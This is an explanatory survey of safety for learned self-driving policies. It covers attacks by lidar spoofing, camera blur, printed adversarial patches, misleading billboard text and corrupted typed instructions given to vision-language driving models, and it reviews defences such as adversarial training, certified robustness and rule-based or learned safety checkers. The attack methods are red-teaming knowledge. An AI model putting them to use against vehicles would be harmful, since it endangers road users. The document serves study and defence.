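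A false obstacle is dangerous because the car may brake hard in front of a lorry or swerve into the next lane to avoid it. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) simulated lidar returns from a solid object four metres ahead, in five-second bursts. Even with the paper's safety layer correcting the policy's actions, the car crashed or left the road within three seconds of a burst in 11% of the attacks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that spoofed or jammed radar.

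### Attacks in closed loop

A wrong output on one frame may not cause a crash, because the policy may correct it on the next frame. Closed-loop tests show whether the errors last long enough to matter. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran two end-to-end policies, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA while disturbing only the cameras. One disturbance imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's image stabiliser. With blur in every frame, Transfuser's Driving Score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's fell from 74.2 to 1.5. With blur in every eleventh frame, or about twice a second, Transfuser's score still fell to 36, but Interfuser's fell only to 70.

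The other disturbances had less regular effects. Under simulated electromagnetic interference, which puts coloured strips across the image, Interfuser's scores ranged from 12.6 to 100, and some were higher than its score without an attack. The test used only one route, so one collision more or less can change the score a great deal. The smaller differences may be due to chance, but the collapse under continuous blur is too large for that.

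The attacker can also be another driver. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD and VAD, another end-to-end policy, in closed loop. Both did well in steady traffic, with route completion above 80%, but clearly worse when surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially. In one example, UniAD planned to move away from the other car but still hit it, while VAD took no evasive action. The policies' sensors worked normally, and the images were genuine. A sufficiently aggressive vehicle can hit anyone, so such a test counts against a policy only if a competent driver could have avoided the collision.

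Physical closed-loop tests are rarer. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, drove two small robot vehicles around an indoor-scale track. Printed patches on a stop sign and on another robot lowered the share of completed runs from 72.22% to 11.11% (from 13 to 2 runs out of 18). The test was small, but the printed patches worked on moving vehicles.

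### Written text as a way in

Models that read text can be misled by words as well as by patterns. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) edited street scenes and told a vision-language model to drive ahead. When a billboard read "TURN RIGHT", the model turned right. In another scene, the same unprotected setup ignored a genuine "Road Closed" sign and drove on. Training a model to disregard written instructions would fix the first error but make the second worse, so the model has to judge which signs have authority over the road.

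*CHAI* (2025) reports that a sign reading "Turn izquierda", in mixed English and Spanish, made a model command a left turn. Both studies recorded the action a model chose for individual driving images, so they don't show how often a car would have crashed.

An advertisement can also carry an optimised pattern instead of words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed such patterns on a simulated bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. They attacked three driving models and could see only the models' answers, not their internals. The models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack. The failures lasted a mean of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, so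 averaging over a few frames wouldn't have removed them. At two frames a second, they lasted three to four seconds, during which a car travelling at the crossing scenario's 30 km/h covers roughly 30 metres.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) manipulated the typed instructions instead of the images. They scrambled letters, changed capitals and added stray characters without changing the meaning, then gave the text to two of NVIDIA's vision-language-action models, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. In closed loop on 50 simulated clips, the corrupted text shifted the car's position beyond a set threshold in 72% of the clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. The effect on safety was much smaller, with three to four additional collisions for Alpamayo 1. The researchers subtracted the deviation of an uncorrupted run to account for simulator variation, but uncorrupted runs can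 also differ from each other, so part of the 72% may be noise.

Clearly written malicious instructions hardly changed the path. *CausalDriveBench* similarly found that contradictory reasons barely moved Alpamayo-1.5's path, so the models were more sensitive to the form of the text than to its meaning. The closed-loop runs used random corruption, without a search for the most harmful version, so a bad microphone or a faulty speech recogniser could have a similar effect without an attacker.

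### How well the attacks work on commercial cars

Attacks that work in a laboratory may fail outdoors, on a product whose internals the attacker doesn't know. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested stickers from three published methods on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The stickers were meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars' sign recognition. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original publications reported for attacks transferred to unfamiliar networks.

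Wang and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to memory. In three of the four cars, a sign that was visible for one second stayed registered for at least a minute, until the car had passed its position. Suppose a car has five separate opportunities to detect a sign, and an attack has a 50% chance of deceiving the detector each time. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to work all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, while making the car register a false sign requires it to work only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. Memory therefore protects against hidden signs but makes false ones more effective. The tests on commercial cars covered only hidden signs, so the 28 failures don't show that the cars would resist false ones.

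Memory can't be the whole explanation either. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the two successful attacks deceived the same car, which had memory. The other attacks may have failed because the manufacturers' networks differ too much from the public ones used to design the stickers.

The failures are limited evidence for other reasons too. Three runs without a success are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 63% for that combination, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The cars drove at 5 mph in bright sun, and the attacks were all several years old. The designs were also fixed, whereas a determined attacker could buy the car and keep adjusting the sticker. Still, the results contradict the assumption that an attack that works on a research model will also work on a product. Fernandez and colleagues rely on earlier findings of such transfer to justify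 testing only in simulation.

The tested function recognises signs and shows them to the driver. It isn't an end-to-end policy, and a missing symbol on the dashboard isn't a dangerous action. The tests don't show whether commercial end-to-end policies resist such attacks equally well.

Combining sensors can make an attack harder, but only if the policy uses the sensor that the attack doesn't affect. TransFuser++ failed to use its lidar in this way at Fail2Drive's printed wall. Both of the policies that Sahu and colleagues attacked also had lidar, and both failed under continuous blur even though the attack didn't affect the lidar.

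Researchers carried out all the attacks described here. If malicious attacks on real roads are rare, they probably cause few crashes today, and someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler means, such as removing a stop sign or dropping a rock from a bridge. But their rarity is little evidence about the policies themselves, because the number of attacks depends on people's motives and opportunities, which can change faster than the number of natural faults such as muddy lenses. Crash investigators may also overlook a sticker. And one successful design could affect every car running the same network, rather than only those at one junction, as a missing stop sign does.

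### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the policy on the attacks. For each training example, a program searches the permitted set *S* for a harmful change, and the network then learns to give the correct output for the changed input. In terms of the losses above, training looks for network weights θ that minimise the worst case:

min over θ of E[max over δ in *S* of ℓ(π_θ(*x* + δ))]

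In practice, training uses a smooth loss instead of the 0 or 1 above, and the search doesn't always find the worst change. A 20-step search adds roughly 20 times the computation of an ordinary training update to each update. Developers can reduce this computation by retraining only part of the model. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrains only the image-processing part of a model that controls a robot arm. Adversarial training also often makes a network somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs, so a car could make more errors on ordinary roads in exchange for fewer under attack.

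Adversarial training is limited mainly by the choice of *S*. Training against faint pixel patterns gives no assurance about stickers, and training against either gives no assurance about a car that cuts in. For example, after adversarial training, the detectors could easily filter out the conspicuous road poster that had succeeded up to 91% of the time, but the poster styled like a road surface still succeeded in about 20% of cases.

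Filtering the input first takes fewer resources. Teymoorianfard and colleagues converted text to lower case, removed stray characters and corrected misspelt words against a small vocabulary. With this filter, corruption changed Alpamayo 1's reasoning in 42.8% of cases, down from 83.6%. Sahu and colleagues trained a detector that compares images from overlapping cameras and successive frames, and it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. However, the test used the same three types of attack as the training, and it didn't cover attackers who know about the detector.

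### Certified robustness

Adversarial training cannot rule out that a better search would find a harmful change. Certified robustness requires a mathematical proof that no change within *S* alters the output. For a planner that picks the candidate path with the highest score, the simplest proof uses a bound *L* on how fast any score can change. A disturbance of size *d* can lower the best score and raise the second-best by at most *Ld* each, so if the gap between them is *m*, the choice cannot change as long as *d* is less than *m*/(2*L*). For a large network, *L* is hard to calculate exactly, and safe overestimates are often so high that the proof covers only disturbances close to zero.

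Randomised smoothing avoids calculating *L*. The car runs the planner on many copies of the image with random noise added, and takes the path that the planner chooses most often. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the planner chooses that path with probability *p*, above one half, no disturbance smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the majority choice. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability *p*, and the size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

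Noise with σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 already makes an image very grainy. With that noise and *p* = 0.9, the guarantee covers disturbances up to 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Bouzidi and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 of 255 levels. Changing all 3 million values of a one-megapixel image by that much is a disturbance of size 54, about 170 times larger than the guarantee covers. The car would also have to run the planner many times for each decision.

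Even a large enough guarantee would only show that the planner's output stays the same. If its original path runs into a stopped lorry, the guarantee means that it will keep choosing that path. A limit on pixel changes also does not cover a billboard with a misleading instruction or a driver who brakes without reason.

He and colleagues consider it impractical to prove that a car on open roads is safe in every possible situation, because the computation grows too quickly and the assumptions become too cautious. They know of no autonomous vehicle proven crash-free in this way. They propose proving instead that the overall probability of failure is below a set threshold. For natural variables such as weather, developers can use data to estimate how often each condition occurs. For adversarial variables, He and colleagues suggest assuming the worst behaviour that is reasonable given the law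 and knowledge of the field, so the proof holds only for attackers who behave no worse than assumed.

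## The case for a rule-based checker

Engineers can't test a large driving network enough to rule out rare dangerous actions, and they currently can't prove mathematically that it never produces one. Advocates of a rule-based checker propose passing each action the network outputs through a separate component that allows or blocks it and is small enough to analyse completely. If the analysis covers every action the network could output, the car's safety no longer depends on how good the network is.

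Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that testing cannot be enough. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, an estimate inspired by aviation standards and air bags. That target allows one fatal accident per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it would take about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident. A more modest target would shorten the distance in proportion.

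They didn't think simulation solved the problem either. Suppose a simulator accurately predicts one policy's accident rate. A new policy may very rarely make a strange move that confuses human drivers. If the old policy never made that move, nobody had reason to model how people react to it, so the simulator's accuracy for the old policy doesn't carry over to the new one.

A separate checker can reduce the amount of driving needed to show that dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours and the checker misses one in 1,000 of these actions. A dangerous action then gets through once in a million hours. Confirming a rate that low directly would take 3 million hours without a failure. Testing the policy and the checker separately would take about 3,000 hours of driving and 3,000 dangerous proposals, which engineers can produce in a simulator or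 on a test track. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the test proposals resemble the policy's real errors and the two components don't tend to fail together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to sensing, and estimate that if the sensor systems are independent, about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to support a target of one fatality per billion hours.

### Simple components in charge of complex ones

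The idea is older than learned driving. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, reliable controller can take over from a complex one. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the simple one and gains the features of the complex one.

Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved the slow program correct, but nobody has managed to verify the fast one. A small, verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in a single pass that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast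 program does.

A controller for a physical system is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test, permitting any command, even an odd one, that would keep the system in a state from which the simple controller can recover. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one. The secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control methods, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

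A second complex controller would not do the same job, even if a different team built it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, reports Sha's finding that splitting development effort between diverse versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how the versions are combined. The most important requirement is a simple core that can keep the critical functions running. The faulty component must also be unable to corrupt or delay that core.

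Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied the principle to self-driving cars by pairing an "actuator" with a monitor. The actuator is the learned software, which usually works but may sometimes be unsafe, and the monitor is a simpler safety function that can overrule it. As long as the monitor works, a failure of the learned software makes the car drive badly, perhaps by stopping unnecessarily, but doesn't make it dangerous. Koopman and Wagner mention an unmanned US Army vehicle, the APD, as the first to use such a monitor. They thought it feasible to apply existing software safety methods to such a system, even though certifying the learning algorithms themselves remained very difficult.

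One of those existing methods comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles. It grades safety requirements from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. Grade D requires the most rigorous development, while a grade called QM requires only ordinary quality management. Engineers may divide a requirement between two components if each can fulfil it alone. A grade D requirement can become two B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and a QM. The last division suits a learned policy because the checker must meet the whole D requirement and the network only has to meet QM.

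This division is valid only if the components are sufficiently independent, and it doesn't reduce the checker's task. A checker developed to grade D also needs obstacle information that meets grade D. If that information comes from the same camera software that the policy uses, that software must also meet grade D. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the standard deals with broken hardware and software bugs. A checker that correctly applied a badly chosen rule could comply with the standard and still let the car crash.

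The older examples also make the idea look more promising than it is for cars, for two reasons. The component that checks the sorted list has the complete list, but a checker in a car has only an estimate of its surroundings and has to predict what will happen next. And the 777's secondary controller can fly the aircraft, while a simple fallback in a car can usually do little more than stop.

### A formula for the following distance

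Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of rules that turns the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas, so that a car that obeys them won't cause a crash. The car could still be in a crash, because when it is surrounded by traffic it can't stop another driver from hitting it. The formulas cover rear-end collisions, reckless lane changes, right of way and places with limited visibility. A final rule requires the car to avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

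The rule for following another car starts from a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes, but perhaps only gently. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch. The minimum safe gap is

*d* = *vᵣ*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*vᵣ* + *a*ρ)² / (2*bᵣ*) − *v_f*² / (2*b_f*)

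or zero if the result is negative. Here *vᵣ* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, *bᵣ* is the braking that the rear car will achieve at least, and *b_f* is the hardest braking expected from the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

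Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops within 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², its braking distance falls to 28.9 metres and the safe gap to 14.3 metres.

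When the gap becomes too short, the car may take up to the response time before it must brake at *bᵣ* or harder, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that is already stationary must not set off. This provably prevents rear-end collisions, because a crash can only happen after the gap has become too short, and the required response from that moment leaves enough room to stop. With several vehicles nearby, a checker calculates the car's highest permitted acceleration with respect to each one and applies the lowest of these limits, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of their movements.

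*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms that software can analyse rules of this kind. The paper uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to model the lengthwise part of RSS, which governs the distance to cars ahead, and to prove that no collisions occur in the model. It then turns the model into Python code in steps that preserve the proof, and uses simulation to look for disagreements between the model and the simulated car.

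But the proof holds only for the values that go into the formula. Suppose a checker assumes braking of 8 m/s² and correctly calculates that the 14.3-metre gap is enough, but worn tyres limit the car to 4 m/s². In the worst case above, the car hits the one in front about two seconds after that one starts braking, while still closing at 11.5 m/s (42 km/h).

More cautious values can make the safe gap impractically long. If the front car might stop instantly, the last term disappears and the gap at 4 m/s² grows to 68 metres, more than three seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that normal traffic couldn't flow under that assumption. They want regulators to set the values, possibly with different ones for wet or icy roads. The guarantee would then depend partly on a public decision about how much risk to accept in return for usable roads.

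### Planning a way out before driving on

A checker can test whether a whole planned path leaves the car a way out, instead of testing distances between pairs of cars. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, required that the space the automated car could occupy never overlap with the space anyone else could occupy. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, explain that the car should run this check on the road because there are too many possible traffic situations to verify in advance, while on the road it only needs to verify the one it is in.

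The range of positions a car could reach grows quickly with time. If a car travelling at 10 m/s may brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², it will have moved between 7.5 and 12.5 metres after one second, and between 10 and 30 metres after two. Within a few seconds, the possible positions of nearby cars can fill the road, so a checker that required a clear path for the whole plan would reject nearly every plan.

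Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve this by verifying only the start of the plan and attaching an emergency path to it. Their checker calculates every position that other road users could legally reach, then finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still brake or swerve to safety. From there it plans an emergency path to a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing still in a suitable place. The car executes the plan only if both parts pass. Otherwise, it continues along the previous verified path, including the emergency ending if no new plan passes in time. Since the car starts at a standstill and always has a verified path to follow, it stays safe as long as the assumptions hold.

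In the earlier example, a lorry is stopped 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With the test car's reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking limited to 4 m/s², the car needs about 28.3 metres to stop, so the emergency path must start within 0.12 seconds. If braking at 8 m/s² were guaranteed, the stopping distance would be 16.2 metres and the policy would have almost a second to correct its plan. Intervening later gives the policy more chances to correct its plan but leaves less room for error if the brakes or the measured distance are worse than assumed.

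Pek and Althoff tested this approach in 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series car. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved the car from side to side. It drove the car towards a foam dummy vehicle at about 10 m/s, and the checker stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In another, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked. The car avoided a collision in all 127 experiments, and verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three that they describe in detail. The result with the bad planner supports the claim that the checker can work regardless of the policy's quality. However, the traffic was simple, and the other vehicle moved only in the car's model of its surroundings.

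They also tested the checker on recordings from dense traffic near Munich, using a human driver's actions in place of the planner's. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%) failed. The researchers examined each failure and judged 54 to be false interventions. Missing right-of-way rules explained 33 of these. For example, the checker allowed for an oncoming car turning across the road when that car should have waited. Numerical errors caused another 14, and a vehicle that left the mapped area caused the remaining 7.

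Of the 47 failures that they considered justified, 26 came from the human driver following too closely, 18 from high uncertainty about the surroundings, and 3 from a pedestrian suddenly entering the road. The 18 failures caused by uncertainty did not necessarily involve a real danger. The longest false intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The checks ran on recordings, so it is unknown how following drivers would have reacted.

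*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) applies the method to critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe paths even when its planner was unaware of other road users. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* quotes Althoff as saying that the checker prevented accidents without any loss of driving performance, and notes that this conclusion comes from simulations.

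*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* guarantees "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because it expects other people to follow common-sense rules, which they may not do, but their own proof doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light. The proof also assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. Pek and Althoff do not consider learned planners for the emergency path, because that path must be ready on time and open to inspection.

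### Correcting a command as little as possible

A checker can use a barrier function to change the policy's command just enough to make it safe. This is a milder response to a small error than replacing the whole plan with an emergency stop. The barrier function measures how much margin the car has left, and the checker limits how fast the car may use it up.

Take a car approaching a stopped lorry, and let *d* be the distance to it, *v* the car's speed and *b* the braking that it can rely on. If the car should stop at least 5 metres away, its margin is

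*h* = *d* − 5 − *v*² / (2*b*)

The last term is the braking distance. As long as *h* isn't negative, the car can still stop in time. The checker requires that *h* never fall faster than α*h*, where α is a constant that engineers choose. With a large margin the car may use it up quickly, but as *h* approaches zero it may do so only very slowly, so *h* never becomes negative. If the car's acceleration is *u*, the distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the braking distance grows at the rate *vu*/*b*. The requirement then becomes

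*u* ≤ *b* × (α*h*/*v* − 1)

Suppose the car is 20 metres away, travelling at 10 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its braking distance is 10 metres and its margin is 5 metres. With α = 1 per second, the highest permitted acceleration is 5 × (5/10 − 1) = −2.5 m/s². The checker would replace a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² with braking at 2.5 m/s², but would leave a command to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged. With α = 2, the limit would be zero, so the car could hold its speed a little longer but would have to brake harder later. When the margin reaches zero, the limit is −5 m/s², the full braking that the car can rely on, so a permitted command always exists in this example.

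A real command includes steering as well as acceleration. The checker then picks the permitted command that is closest to the policy's:

*u*\* = the permitted *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_policy‖²

This is a projection onto the set of permitted commands. If each requirement is linear in the command, as above, a small optimisation program can compute the projection quickly.

Closeness isn't always a good guide, though. Engineers have to decide how much steering counts as equivalent to how much braking, and a different choice can turn a stop into a swerve. With a lorry ahead and a car close behind, there may be no command that satisfies the limits for both, so the checker needs an order of priority. The calculation also depends as heavily on *b* and *d* as RSS does on its values. If the car in the example can brake at only 3 m/s², its braking distance is 16.7 metres and the margin that the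 checker calculated as 5 metres is negative.

### SafetyNet on the streets of San Francisco

An early learned planner with a rule-based checker drove on public roads in San Francisco. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, trained the planner on 300 hours of human driving (*SafetyNet*, 2021). It produced a path from a list of detected road users, a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights, all supplied by other software, so it wasn't end-to-end.

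The checker tests whether the car can physically follow the planner's proposed path, whether the path breaks certain traffic rules, for example by running a red light or leaving the road, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If the path fails a test, the checker generates alternatives that follow the lane while holding a speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It discards any that also fail and chooses the remaining one closest to the original.

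Vitelli and colleagues report that the checker reduced collisions by 95% in a closed-loop simulation based on 80 hours of recorded driving held out of the training data. Each scene lasted 25 seconds. The simulated car could leave its recorded path. Other road users followed their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid it. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Planner alone | Planner with checker | Change |
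|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The planner alone collided about once every 11 miles, so the checker had many errors to correct. With the checker, the car still collided once every 217 miles. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for human drivers is one reported crash in about 526,000 miles, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the simulation also counted passing within 5 centimetres of a road edge as a collision. If the recorded cars averaged 20 mph, the test covered about 1,600 miles, and the car with the checker collided only about seven times. With so few collisions, the exact rate would be quite uncertain, but a drop from roughly 146 to seven is far too large to be chance.

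Planners trained on far less data collided much more often without the checker, but with it their collision rate was also close to zero. This is good evidence for the central claim, since the rules made up for large differences in skill. The checker corrected typical errors such as cutting corners, treating a bus as if it were the length of a car, and failing to yield to oncoming traffic.

The simulation also made the checker's task easier, because the scenes contained only the recorded output of the perception software, not the raw sensor data. If the software had missed a pedestrian on the road, that pedestrian didn't exist in the simulation and the car couldn't hit them. The 95% therefore measures how well rules correct bad plans when the list of objects is assumed to be complete. Even then, some errors got through. In one case, the planner had brought the car close to the line separating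 it from oncoming traffic when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The checker had no limit on how close the car could get to the line, and its fallback didn't keep a comfortable distance.

The road test covered just over 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers ready to take over. The checker was in control about 7.9% of the time. Vitelli and colleagues take this to mean that the planner drives safely most of the time and needs help in certain situations. We can't tell from this figure how many of the interventions were necessary. Even if there were no collisions, 150 miles can only bound the collision rate at one per 50 miles, by the rule of three. The road test shows that the planner and checker work together in a real car in dense traffic, but all the evidence for fewer collisions comes from the simulation.

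### Two systems in a production car

The same division of labour has reached consumer cars. In NVIDIA's driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end system does most of the driving, while a second system, conventionally engineered with separate stages, runs in parallel. NVIDIA calls this second system a "classical safety stack". The company expected the car's most advanced assistance functions to be available on US roads by the end of 2026. They include driving through a city from one address to another, but at automation level 2, so the driver must supervise at all times.

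NVIDIA claims that the second system adds redundancy and keeps the car within defined safety limits. In its announcement, NVIDIA gives no figures for how often the second system intervenes, misses a dangerous action or brakes without reason. It also doesn't explain how the car resolves a disagreement between the two systems.

The car has an independent five-star safety rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. NVIDIA says the car's active safety functions contributed to it. Euro NCAP tests how well a car protects people in a crash and how it responds in standard emergencies. The rating doesn't isolate the second system's effect on the learned policy's errors. Waymo, which operates cars without drivers, also has a separate layer that validates planned paths. That large companies use such designs shows that their engineers consider a checker worthwhile, but it doesn't measure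 what the checker achieves.

### How much the rules have to cover

The oldest objection to rules in driving is that nobody can write enough of them. Planners built entirely from rules needed new code for every kind of junction, obstacle and local custom, which is why Vitelli and colleagues turned to learning. If people couldn't write enough rules to drive a car, they seem unlikely to write enough to identify dangerous actions.

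Advocates reply that the second task is much smaller, because a checker only has to exclude what is physically unsafe, and the laws of motion are the same in every city. It doesn't have to know how to merge politely or overtake a cyclist. A rule against driving into solid objects applies equally to a deer, a crocodile and a wall with a picture of a road on it. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle parked across the road and still planned to drive into it. The same rule would have excluded that plan, without a separate rule about vehicles parked sideways.

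This reply works well for stationary objects that the checker has detected. It works less well for people, because almost any street contains someone who could step in front of the car. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from the car's path and could set off immediately at 2 m/s, the top walking speed that Pek and Althoff use. The pedestrian could be in front of the car after one second. To exclude a frontal collision, the car's stopping distance must be no longer than the distance it covers in that second. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², this means

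0.3*v* + *v*²/8 ≤ *v*

which gives a top speed of 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h. With braking at 8 m/s² the limit would be 40 km/h. A car that obeyed this rule would have to slow down for everyone standing near the kerb. To drive normally, the checker has to assume that most pedestrians will stay where they are, and perhaps to recognise those who won't. That is a prediction about behaviour, and the laws of motion don't supply it.

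Traffic law causes a similar difficulty. Most of the false interventions on the Munich recordings happened because the checker modelled what other cars could physically do but not who had right of way. Adding right-of-way rules would remove many of them, but the checker would then have to interpret signs, signals and lane markings correctly. SafetyNet's checker already tested for red lights and right of way. Each added rule makes the checker larger, harder to analyse and more dependent on learned perception software. A checker can't apply any rule to an object it hasn't detected, so its value also depends on whether it misses the same objects as the policy.

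Finally, the fallback has to be safer than the action it replaces. Braking to a stop is usually a good choice on a quiet street, but it can cause a crash on a railway crossing, just beyond a blind bend or in the fast lane of a motorway. Pek and Althoff handle this by requiring the emergency path to end in a safe state, so the checker has to identify a safe place to stop and be able to get the car there. On a motorway, this may involve crossing two lanes of moving traffic to reach the shoulder. A fallback that can do this reliably is a second driving system, and analysing it completely is a much bigger task than proving a formula for the following distance.

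## The case for a learned checker

It is easy to write a rule that a car must not hit a pedestrian, but much harder to write one that picks out the people on the pavement who are about to step into the road. Some engineers therefore want to train the checker on data, like the policy, but keep the two separate. It might learn that a ball rolling out from between parked cars is often followed by a child, or that a driver who creeps forward at a junction is about to pull out. In both cases, the car may not break any distance rule until it is too late to stop.

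### Waymo's validation layer

The main industrial example is Waymo, whose December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the learned model that drives its cars. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire ahead. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then verifies these paths. The post leaves open whether that layer is learned.

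Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, was more specific in August 2026. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, he describes an independent, "AI-based" system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The system is a backstop against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. He calls it "non-negotiable" for operating driverless cars safely at scale.

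His main reason is that engineers can't easily trace how a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands reaches a decision. He also told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't reload a bad answer. He said that purely end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since strict standards favour a company with years of testing behind it. Waymo doesn't object to learning itself, and part of its driving model closely resembles Tesla's and Wayve's descriptions of theirs, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

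Waymo has not published how often the layer rejects a path, how many dangerous paths it misses or how many of its rejections are false interventions. Nor has it described the layer's training data, its fallback or any test of its independence. Waymo (2025) lists twelve criteria for deciding whether its driving system is ready for the road, but those criteria and Waymo's crash record concern the system as a whole. The layer's independence is also open to question, because the decoder that generates the paths also produces what Waymo calls "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the shared model could affect both the path and the check.

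Academic researchers have described their learned checkers in much more detail, but have tested them on robot arms and in simulators rather than on a fleet.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

One approach is to raise an alarm when the input looks unlike the training data. Comparing raw pixels would be useless, because a change of light alters almost all of them. Detectors usually compare features instead, the numbers into which a network condenses an image. Engineers record the features *x* of many training images and calculate their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image is then

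*d* = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

If the features are uncorrelated, this means measuring each deviation in standard deviations and combining them as in Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 0.1, and a new image is off by 0.5 in both. That is half a standard deviation in the first feature but five in the second, so the distance is about 5.0. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses this distance as one component of a checker for robot arms.

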